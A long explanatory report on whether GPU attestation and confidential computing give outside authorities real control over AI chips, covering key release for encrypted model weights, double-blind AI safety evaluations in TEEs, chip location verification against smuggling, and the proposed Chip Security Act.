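CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested confidential virtual machines with H100s on Google's cloud. Its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) points out that the GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads into the chip, but doesn't show that the driver itself is trustworthy. A malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange while the GPU correctly reported good firmware. The tenant has to check the driver separately, through the central processor.

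The last row of the table matters most for large training runs. A laboratory with 10,000 GPUs could supply valid reports for 1,000 of them and train a forbidden model on the other 9,000. Each report covers only the chip that someone asked about, so the signatures cannot show how many other chips the laboratory has.

### Extend the evidence to software

A measured virtual machine can change some of the "no" answers to "yes." The CPU hashes the software the virtual machine starts with and signs the result, much as the GPU does for its firmware.

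Intel's system has one register for the machine's initial contents, mainly its startup firmware, and four more for what it loads later. Software can add to these four registers but cannot simply overwrite them. If *R* is a register's current value and *h* is the hash of the next component, the new value is

*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *h*),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two numbers end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they arrived. A program that loads late cannot erase the record of an earlier one.

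CENSUS tested whether an outsider could predict these values. Its team packed the kernel and startup settings of a standard Ubuntu image into a single file and ran the image on Google's cloud. One of the four later registers matched the prediction exactly. The team did not try to predict another, whose contents vary more, and others stayed at zero because this way of booting did not use them. A Google tool could reproduce the value for the startup firmware, although Google does not publish the firmware's source code.

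CENSUS also built a procedure that links the processor's evidence to the GPU's:

1. The client sends a nonce to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and certificate. It obtains a signed report from the processor that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the signature, the registers, the nonce and the hash. It now knows that a connection using this certificate ends inside the machine it has just checked.
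4. Over this connection, the client asks for the GPU's attestation. The virtual machine confirms that confidential mode is on, that developer mode is off and that the GPU is ready. It then obtains a token and sends it back.
5. The client validates the token against its policy and uploads the workload.

The workload arrives in the last step, after both attestations, so neither report contains a hash of it. This is fine for a client, who already knows what they will upload. But an outside authority would learn only that the machine started properly, not what the client then ran on it.

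The evidence covers a training program only if whoever prepares the virtual machine builds the program into the measured image or adds its hash to a register before the program starts. On a rented machine, the tenant decides whether to do this. The check on the driver can also depend on the customer. Google Cloud advises customers to turn on Secure Boot, which allows only GPU drivers signed by the operating system's distributor to load. An authority could publish an approved image and accept reports only from that image, but the owner could still start a different one on the same hardware.

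The image must also limit what users can run. If it includes a general tool that runs any script a user sends, its hashes will be the same whether the script predicts the weather or trains a cyberweapon. Similarly, an approved training program can produce very different models from different data. The authority would need to require a specific program and also identify its data and settings.

It would also have to trust more companies. CENSUS found no public way to rebuild the Intel module that isolates the virtual machines and confirm its hash. It also found that Intel could in principle sign an altered report without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers such abuse unlikely, and a commercial customer would probably agree, but a government that suspected Intel of working with a rival might not.

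### When the verdict is bad

A failed check produces an error or a false result, and the relying party decides how to respond. Nvidia gives the following advice for the main failures.

| Failure | Nvidia's advice to the user |
|---|---|
| The nonce does not match | Try again, perhaps with another driver version, and report the problem if it persists |
| The report's signature is invalid | Retrieve the report again, and tell Nvidia if it still fails |
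| Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain | Stop using the device or software and get a replacement |
| Nvidia has revoked the driver's or VBIOS's reference file | Switch to a version that Nvidia has not revoked |
| The hashes do not match | Restart in production mode with supported versions, and replace the system if it still fails |

All of this advice is for a person. Nvidia does not describe the service sending the GPU a command to shut down in any of these cases. Nvidia's attestation library also only returns a code to the program that called it. The program might stop, warn the user or carry on, depending on how its developer wrote it.

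In the white paper's last step, the relying party will "allow the device to communicate or block it". This relying party is a tenant protecting its own virtual machine, and if it blocks the GPU, the host can still use the GPU for other work.

Revocation works the same way. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes the service that supplies a certificate's status to verifiers on request. When Nvidia revokes a chip's certificate, that status changes, and verifiers that check it will then reject the chip. The documented procedure doesn't send the revocation to the chip or stop it from computing, so Nvidia has to advise the user to stop using it. Nvidia can also place a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the results.

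A revoked certificate could hurt a cloud company that sells confidential computing, since careful customers would refuse the chip. A laboratory that trains models on its own GPUs has no such customers to lose and can skip attestation.

Withdrawing firmware may have a stronger effect than revoking a certificate. According to Nertney's white paper, Nvidia's Ampere generation, which preceded the H100's, added an external controller that checks whether firmware is still valid. On boards that have the controller, this check could stop a withdrawn version from starting, but the owner could install a newer signed version and then run any program.

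### Who makes the GPU ready

The GPU does need one step in the procedure before it can work. In confidential mode, an H100 accepts no jobs until someone turns on a switch called the ready state. CENSUS found that on Google's cloud, the virtual machine had to turn it on again after every reboot.

The virtual machine's user sets the GPU's ready state. According to Nertney's deployment guide, this step prevents accidental use before the user has finished checking the GPU. Nvidia's software can set the state automatically after a successful check, but the guide mentions no requirement that the user first give the GPU proof of a good verdict. Gu and colleagues also describe the step as the user's choice after the verifier reports its result. CENSUS adds that the attestation report does not include the ready state, so a relying party cannot tell from the report alone whether the GPU has started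 accepting work.

The ready state therefore protects a careful tenant from a mistake. If the tenant also owns the chip, the same party turns on confidential mode, checks the report and sets the switch. No outside authority takes part in these steps.

Asad and Grunseid seem to describe a stronger barrier. In the background section of their Blackwell benchmark, they write that the GPU releases its session keys "only after the attestation chain validates". If the GPU did withhold its keys until an outsider approved their release, attestation would come much closer to a veto.

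The documented order of events does not support this reading. In Nertney's guide, the driver and the GPU exchange keys automatically when the driver loads, and the user runs the attestation afterward through the same driver. By then each side has already computed its own keys, so there is nothing left to release. The local verifier or Nvidia's servers perform the validation, and the relying party judges the result.

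Asad and Grunseid may mean that the tenant's software should not use the keys for real work until the GPU has passed, which is good practice. Nertney's white paper also treats the key exchange and the retrieval of the report as two parts of setting up a secure session, so the two are easy to confuse. Asad and Grunseid's experiments measured speed, so they can't settle the question. Nvidia could have changed the order between the H100, which Nertney's documents cover, and the Blackwell B200 that Asad and Grunseid tested. Anyone who wants to rely on such a change should ask Nvidia which part of the chip validates the report, and against whose policy.

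### A signed statement and a hardware condition

Attestation produces a signed statement of a particular chip's state when it answered a particular nonce. Anyone who trusts Nvidia's keys can rely on that statement from anywhere. The chip behaves the same whether or not anyone reads the statement.

The H100's hardware, by contrast, requires its firmware to carry Nvidia's signature. This requirement applies even if nobody outside the building hears about the check, and the owner cannot waive it or meet it without Nvidia.

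The ready state is also a hardware condition, because the GPU does no work in confidential mode until it is set. But the tenant can meet this condition without anyone else's help. Whether a feature gives an outside authority a veto therefore depends on what the chip does if everyone ignores its reports, and on who can satisfy any remaining condition.

On an H100, only the firmware check depends on someone other than the owner or tenant. Nvidia approves each firmware version once, before anyone has decided what to run. To let an outside party veto a training run, the chip would need to make a similar check before or during the run, for a permission that the owner cannot create.

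## Use attestation to withhold a model or data

Current Nvidia chips don't need an outsider's permission to compute, but a particular job may need a secret that an outsider holds. For example, a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) may arrive encrypted. Whoever holds the decryption key, even if they own none of the hardware, can demand an attestation first and withhold the key if the result is unsatisfactory. This is called key release, and it is the only real power to refuse a run that today's chips support.

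### License a model to a bank

Suppose a developer wants to license its model to a bank that insists on using its own servers, and worries that someone at the bank will copy the weights. Nvidia publishes a design for this situation. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the order of events, which for the bank would go as follows:

1. The developer builds and signs a virtual machine image with the software that runs the model. It encrypts the weights and writes a policy listing the image, hardware and settings it will accept. It puts the key and the policy on a key server.
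2. The bank switches its GPUs to confidential mode and starts the developer's image.
3. A verifier sends a fresh nonce. The virtual machine returns signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU, with hashes of its own software.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the policy.
5. The key server confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded, then sends the key over an encrypted channel.
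6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The bank carries all the network traffic, so it could intercept the message in step 5. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to stop the bank from reading it. As in CENSUS's procedure, the virtual machine ties a new public key to its attestation. The sender encrypts the message with that key, and only the matching private key, which stays in protected memory, can decrypt it.

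In this arrangement, the chip owner is the customer, and it runs a virtual machine that it cannot look inside. This reverses the usual roles in a cloud, where the customer is a tenant who shuts out the chip owner to protect the tenant's own work.

In Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the virtual machine gets no key if the bank has altered the image or even changed the number of virtual processors, or if a GPU is in ordinary mode. According to Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling*, if an emergency repair changes a measured component, the server also stops releasing keys until someone has reviewed and registered the new measurement.

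The GPUs still work after every one of these refusals. The bank has lost the use of one file.

### Who controls the key server

The power to refuse belongs to whoever controls the key server. Nvidia's design puts the server on the customer's premises but has a separate authority release the keys. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator. If the bank could bribe or replace that person, it could get the keys even if the developer refused.

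Cloud customers have a similar problem. ANSSI points out that they often use the cloud company's own key service, so they still have to trust the company. Customers can use an independent key provider or run their own key server, but then an outage in the cloud, at the key server, or in the connection between them stops the whole service.

ANSSI also wrote in October 2025 that no hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, could yet check a confidential virtual machine's attestation directly. Later that month, Fortanix (2025) announced a joint product with Nvidia in which such a module guards the release of keys. Ordinary software might still do the checking in that product, and a vendor's press release is weak evidence about security.

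The larger weakness is that the bank has the machines. In *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing* (2023), Nvidia offered model vendors protection "even from someone with physical access" to the equipment, but its newer guide lists physical attack among the things its design does not cover. Key release should stop a curious employee, and probably most companies with a contract and a reputation to lose. It would be a poor safeguard against a government that keeps the servers on its own premises.

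### Split the key among several parties

Several parties can share the power to refuse if the key is split among them and rebuilding it takes a minimum number of shares. *EigenAI* (2026) describes such a system for checking the answers of AI models. The system splits the key to users' encrypted requests among *n* holders, any *t* of whom can together provide enough shares to rebuild it. Each holder sends its share only to a TEE that has passed attestation. The TEE rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts the request, runs the model again to check the answer, and erases the key. The same method could protect a model's weights.

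The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested joint custody for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He discusses the project in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill 2026), a note he calls work in progress. In the version that Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them among the founding members. Half of its data centers would be in the United States and the rest in other member countries. One aim is to prevent any single country from controlling AI far beyond human ability.

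Suppose five countries hold shares and any four can rebuild the key. A president who seized the data center in his own country would have the encrypted weights and one share, which is not enough to start the model. A spy who stole one country's share could not start it either. Any two countries could block the model by withholding their shares. That would be useful if a third country had just had a coup, but dangerous if hospitals in all five depended on the model.

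Joint custody would not stop four members from using the model against the fifth, or stop a member from training a different model on the chips in its territory. The Forethought proposal therefore adds kill switches for the data centers themselves and gives the leaders of every founding member access to the switches.

Custody also has to begin before anyone can copy the weights. If engineers train the model in ordinary mode and encrypt it afterward, one of them may have kept a copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, states that TEEs could in principle cover a model from its first training through its use, but that serving a finished model is easier. Asad and Grunseid measured training in confidential mode on a single server, and a joint project's largest run would need far more than one.

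Rival governments may not trust the same chip vendor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same job in several vendors' TEEs, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. But every TEE then holds the secrets, so an attacker needs to break only one.

### Withhold test questions and prompts

The owner of data can also withhold it until they have checked an attestation. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service in which a customer can do this before sending any data to the company's model. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) built a prototype that decrypts a user's messages only inside an attested H100, and found that the added delay was negligible when the model was large enough. *OpenPcc* (2026) provides open-source software for a similar service. A user who doesn't accept the attestation can withhold their question, but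 the company can still serve everyone else.

In a safety test, a developer that sees the auditor's questions could train its model on the answers, and an auditor that receives the weights could leak them. A TEE lets each side withhold its material until the other has agreed to the exact code that will run.

In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the developer and the auditor each encrypt their material and send it into a TEE. The TEE runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement linking that result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When the developer later offers the model to the public, another TEE can compare its hash with the audited model's hash and abort if they differ.

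The team built a prototype with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype used a TEE without a GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The paper lists prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. Its introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the price of an ordinary CPU without a TEE. This cost ratio matters less now because Asad and Grunseid's results on Blackwell suggest that TEEs with GPUs can serve models with far lower overhead.

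Governments have begun to try such tests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute ran biology questions on a model supplied by Anthropic. The TEE ran only code that both had approved, and the evaluation took less than two hours. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, explains that the 2024 trial used only public material. The model was GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and the questions came from a public biology dataset. The trial showed that the procedure worked, but it put nothing valuable at risk.

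A pilot in August 2026 did use real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google put a Gemini Flash-Lite model inside TEEs on its own cloud. The AI auditing group AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested it with unpublished prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

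This result is weaker because Google owned the model under test and also ran the machines, so the evaluators relied on a TEE to keep out the company operating it. ANSSI's warning about hostile administrators applies here. An evaluator with questions about nerve agents, for example, might reasonably want a host that neither side controls.

Some audits need more than the model's answers. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential computing, reports that a demonstration by the policy group Pour Demain let auditors examine a model's internal activity inside a TEE, with an overhead of 33–38%.

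All these audits depend on the developer's consent. An auditor can refuse to run its questions, but a developer that fails the test still has its weights and chips.

### Four cases

How much an outsider can refuse depends on where the model came from and who already has it.

| Situation | What an outsider can refuse | What the chip owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner rents someone else's encrypted model | The key to that model | Run another model, or train one |
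| The owner trained the model itself | Nothing, unless the training needed the outsider's data | Run, copy and retrain the model |
| The weights are public | Nothing | Run, copy and retrain the model |
| The outsider has already released the key | The next release | Continue the current session, or use any copy that has escaped |

**The owner rents an encrypted model.** In May 2026, Nvidia announced that customers could try Google's Gemini on their own Dell PowerEdge XE9780 servers, with confidential computing protecting the model. Nvidia said models from SpaceXAI would follow. If the product follows Nvidia's published design, Google can withhold the decryption key from a customer it distrusts.

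But Dell also offers five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for the same type of server. A customer who lost access to Gemini could run one of them on the same GPUs. If the open model were nearly as good, Google's refusal would only inconvenience the customer.

**The owner trained the model itself.** Training from scratch starts with random weights and needs code, data and chips, all of which a large laboratory has. No outsider holds a secret that the run needs, so none can stop it by withholding one. Even if the laboratory turns on confidential mode to protect its weights from thieves, it writes its own release policy and keeps its own keys.

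A law could require the laboratory to train inside a TEE and give a regulator a share of the key. The regulator could then block use of that copy of the model. But an H100 works just as well with confidential mode off, so the laboratory could break the law and train a second model that way. The regulator would have to rely on inspectors and courts to enforce the law.

Some training depends on data that others own. NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* covers federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each can check the others' attestations and decline to take part. A hospital could keep its patients' scans out of a project this way, though the other hospitals could train a model without those scans.

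**If the weights are public**, there is no key to withhold. The same applies to weights that someone has stolen and decrypted. Confidential computing can still hide what a user asks an open-weight model, which if anything makes an outside authority's job harder.

If the outsider has already released the key, disabling it may not stop a machine that is already running. In Nvidia's tests, a disabled key takes effect when the virtual machine next boots or starts the service. A machine that received the key on Monday and has not restarted may still be answering queries on Friday.

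### Short-lived keys

A developer can shorten that delay by writing the image to pass attestation again every hour and to erase the key and the decrypted weights if no renewal arrives. The bank cannot remove this rule without changing the image's hash, which would cause the key server to reject it. The image also needs a clock that the bank cannot slow down.

If a developer discovers that a customer is using its model to plan cyberattacks, it could end that use within an hour with a short-lived key, whereas with a key that lasts until the next restart, it would have to persuade the customer to switch off the machine.

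Frequent checks don't have to add much delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured attestation 100 times on a machine with an Intel processor and an H200, a GPU closely related to the H100. Checking the application as well added about 1% to the time needed to check the virtual machine and the GPU. However, the team supplied one signing key by hand instead of fetching it from a key server, so the measurement does not cover a full renewal.

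Short-lived keys only help while the weights stay inside the TEE. If someone gets the decrypted weights out, through a hardware attack, a bug in the serving software or a policy that allowed export, later refusals have no effect on that copy. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that dishonest holders can keep running or reselling such a model at full quality. It proposes building a lock into the model itself, so that a leaked copy is useful only to someone with an access key. That could make a stolen model less valuable, but the thief could still use their chips to train another.

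## Test the schemes that report to governments

Key release is of little use to a government that wants some control over AI chips abroad, because the government rarely holds a secret that the chips' owners need. The United States has turned instead to location verification, in which a chip helps prove roughly where it is. Congress is close to requiring some form of it for advanced AI chips sold abroad, and Nvidia already offers software for it. Location verification can use a chip's built-in keys to inform an outside authority, but it doesn't let the authority stop the chip. It is therefore a good test of how much an authority gains from reports alone.

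These schemes are a response to smuggling. The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in August 2022, and a black market followed, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the restrictions, but it has no good way to tell which chips sold to Malaysia, for example, are still there. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that location checks would at least separate the chips that are probably where they should be from those that need investigating.

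### Time a signed reply

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method, which relies on landmark servers, trusted computers at known locations. A server sends the chip a fresh nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back. The server then stops the clock and checks the signature.

No signal travels faster than light, and light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server in kilometers can be at most

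*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*.

We divide by two because the signal travels there and back, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km.

Suppose a company has bought chips for a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of the server and cannot be in China.

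If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km. It might be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a slow network. Cables rarely run in straight lines, and network equipment and the time the chip spends signing add delay, so the chip can seem farther away than it is. The owner can also slow down a reply on purpose, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A short delay is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but we can infer very little about its location from a long one.

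The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, which is the one least delayed by congestion. Several servers can narrow the area further, because the chip must lie within range of all of them. Location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out a move across the border. A careful authority would also allow for radio links, whose signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. This raises the limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km.

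Each chip has its own key, so a chip in Johor cannot pass a location check for one smuggled to Shenzhen. A smuggler would have to extract the key from the smuggled chip and use it on a computer in Johor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is good if each chip has to be cracked separately, but it would be much weaker if someone found a firmware flaw that let software steal the keys from every chip of the same model.

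The method is cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer attributes a higher estimate to IAPS of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Renting existing cloud servers, as a demonstration on H100s did, might explain some of the difference. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $160 million worth of chips in a single Texas smuggling case.

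### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had built an optional feature that could show which country a chip was in. The feature would use the GPU's confidential computing capabilities. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) adds that the feature estimated the country from how long a chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

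Nvidia previewed the product that month as a tool for data center managers to watch for overheating, power spikes and failing parts. Nvidia described it as an opt-in service that customers install themselves and that cannot change how a GPU works. The company also said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A small program on each server, called the agent, collects readings from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. The agent can read the machine's state but not change it. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code and offers the service free to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-center GPUs.

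Fleet Intelligence also attests GPUs daily or on demand, using Nvidia's usual attestation service, and shows the customer a pass or a fail for each. Attestation works only on Blackwell and the next generation, Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can only monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

For a Hopper chip, the authority depends on what the agent sends, and the agent runs on a machine the owner controls. A dishonest owner could alter the agent and invent readings for chips that are no longer in the building. On Blackwell, the owner would find it harder to forge the signed measurements but could still falsify unsigned readings, such as temperature or how busy the chip is.

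It is also unclear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. Nvidia's launch post describes "compute zones", groups of servers that the customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, but does not mention timing a reply. An auditor should ask whether the location comes from the customer's own description or from a timed signature, because the customer's description would be much weaker evidence.

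It is also unclear whether the attestation works outside confidential mode. Nvidia promises checks on every GPU in the fleet and doesn't list confidential mode as a requirement, which suggests that ordinary mode is enough. But the service uses the same attestation software as confidential computing, and Nvidia's troubleshooting advice for that software includes checking that confidential mode is on. Nvidia doesn't say why it left out Hopper, but perhaps only newer chips can attest in ordinary mode. Anyone with a B200 could test whether it can by resetting it into ordinary mode and requesting a report. If the request failed, an owner could stop the signed reports by changing one setting and still use the GPU.

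In either case, Fleet Intelligence cannot shut down a chip. Nvidia's documentation for the customer's side of the service lists functions for viewing the fleet, its health, alerts and reports, but none for disabling a GPU.

### The new duty for neoclouds

Nvidia began making the voluntary service compulsory for some customers in November 2026. According to Exame, Bloomberg reported on 6 November that new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to use Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that the same would apply to neoclouds outside the United States, which are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. They would have to use the tool to show auditors from the Bureau of Industry and Security which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the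 requirement covers only "some" overseas providers.

Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos* (2026) points out that nobody outside Nvidia yet knows when the duty starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has announced no penalties. The choice of generations matters because a rule that covered Hopper would require reports without signed evidence. Nvidia could stop selling to a company that refuses, but the agent gives Nvidia no way to stop chips the company already has.

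Nvidia says the tool currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs. A single frontier developer typically has more than that, so the tool still doesn't cover most of the world's AI chips.

The duty might have helped in the best-known smuggling investigation. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and an Nvidia partner since 2023, allegedly bought servers that ended up with a technology company in Shanghai. Signed reports with timed replies could have shown that the servers were missing. But smugglers also use shell companies and distributors, which buy the chips, ship them on and then disappear. A duty on neoclouds would not apply to those companies.

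The wrong customer can also use a chip that stays in the right place. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data center capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. They can train models there without smuggling anything, and the chips would pass every location check. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a separate rule that requires overseas data centers serving customers in certain countries to identify who is using the chips. That rule relies on data centers to report their customers truthfully, because a GPU's attestation doesn't identify the customer.

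### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for chip exports. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to impose this requirement. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), which Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga drafted in August 2025 for the annual defense bill, would extend the deadline to a year.

Huizenga's draft would require an advanced AI chip to have a "chip security mechanism that permits location verification" before anyone could export it or transfer it within a foreign country. Despite its name, the mechanism could be an in-person inspection. The draft accepts several kinds, each with its own weakness.

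| Accepted mechanism | What it could reveal | How a dishonest owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | Chips missing on the day of the visit | Show the inspector fake servers |
| Certificates from a US-based company that controls the chips | Chips the company cannot account for | Mislead the company, or get it to certify falsely |
| Timed replies to a landmark server | Chips too far away to answer in time | Steal the chip's key, or stop answering |

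The Commerce Department could also accept any other mechanism that establishes location with significant confidence.

Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The Commerce Department could verify who owns each chip and where it is, and keep a record of both.

The draft does not require Commerce to demand a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. Huizenga's text also does not prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process, although *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the draft bill does. Within two years, Commerce would have to study ways to prevent unauthorized use. If it identified improvements, it would have to require them within another two years. A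 later administration might use this provision to try to introduce some form of enforcement inside the chip, though chipmakers would probably challenge it.

By 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in March, and the Senate had included it in its version of the defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the measures had changed little, and she describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text keeps that choice, a company might be able to comply without any signed reply from a chip.

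The chip industry opposed the Act. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Act's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, one of the Act's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could comply. According to Infobae's account of that report, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

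The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, answers the association by pointing to prototypes on H100s and to Nvidia's own statement that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the industry's objection harder to defend. But the prototypes don't show how often the checks would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to fool them.

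The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that timed replies were the cheapest of the options, according to Infobae's account of the same MIT Technology Review report. MIT Technology Review also considered them the hardest to evade. If both judgments are right, an authority would have little reason to rely on audits or certificates alone.

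### When a chip falls silent

Suppose the chips in Johor report every day, and then 2,000 of them stop. They may be on their way to China, but the data center may also have lost its connection, switched the machines off for repairs or removed the agent because it slowed something down. If 1% of 100,000 chips were offline on a normal day, the authority would have to account for 1,000 chips even if no one had cheated.

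Huizenga's draft doesn't list a chip going silent among the events an exporter must report. Disabling a security mechanism counts as tampering, so an exporter who learned that the owner had deliberately removed the agent would have to report it. An unexplained outage might not qualify. Commerce would need to set a rule, perhaps that an owner must account for any chip that has been silent for a week.

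The next step would be an inspection, and inspections have been a weak point. In one case, the Justice Department alleges that smugglers used dummy servers to fool American inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that the checks are often done by salespeople who gain from further sales, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. A timed signature would help because an empty dummy server has no key to sign a nonce.

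If the inspection finds the chips missing, the government can prosecute the people responsible, and Nvidia can stop selling to them. The Justice Department has brought roughly six smuggling cases, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to. Neither step affects the chips already in China, where American courts have no jurisdiction and local sellers face no ban on reselling them.

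Better tips from insiders might make prosecutions more common. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a credible tip would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days. A 100-day training run could be more than half finished before the investigation began.

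### Whether punishment is enough

The case for relying on punishment is easiest to see from the owner's side. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch and punish the owner, *L* the owner's loss if they do, and *G* the gain from breaking the rule. An owner who cares only about the expected result will obey if

*pL* > *G*.

Location checks raise *p*. An ordinary cloud company also has a large *L*, because it needs new chips every few years, could lose its customers and lenders, and has executives who could go to prison. The gain from one illicit deal will rarely be worth that risk, so a company like this doesn't need a lock on its chips. Reporting also avoids giving any government a switch that it could misuse or that a hacker could seize.

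The argument assumes the owner will still be around to punish. A shell company that exists to move one shipment has almost nothing to lose, and may have disappeared before its chips miss their first check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power for AI. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant next to what China already had. That is hard to reconcile even with the individual diversions Epoch found evidence of in indictments and investigative reporting, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

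Location checks weren't compulsory for those chips, so their diversion doesn't show that such checks would fail. Punishment can also be slow. Exame reports that, according to prosecutors, smugglers diverted about $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The Justice Department filed charges ten months later, in March 2026, by which time whoever received the servers could have completed three 100-day training runs. Daily checks might have revealed the diversion within a week, but the chips would have continued to work.

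Delay matters much more for a single dangerous run than for ordinary smuggling, where the harm grows with every month of use and a late response still prevents some of it. If an owner needs three months to train a model that gives it a decisive military advantage, a fine in the fourth month is useless, and by then the owner may be too powerful to fine. In this case, *G* in the inequality is so large that a small increase in *p* will not outweigh it.

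Punishment also fails when a state owns the chips or protects their owner. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. In one of the three routes it found, universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly. GZERO Media notes that such purchases are public record. The United States already knows about these chips, so a location report would add little, and Beijing has no reason to punish its own laboratories.

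A report sent to one government department is useful only if that department reads it and acts on it, and an authority may also fail to act on what it learns about its own country's companies. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Commerce Department of clearing Nvidia's exports and cited reports that it had muzzled investigators looking into Megaspeed. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the accusation, which is unproven and comes from a political opponent of the administration.

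The Chip Security Act applies only to chips that go abroad. It would not require an American laboratory's chips in Texas, or the government's own chips, to report to anyone. The Act therefore offers no protection against a president or an executive who uses domestic chips to seize power.

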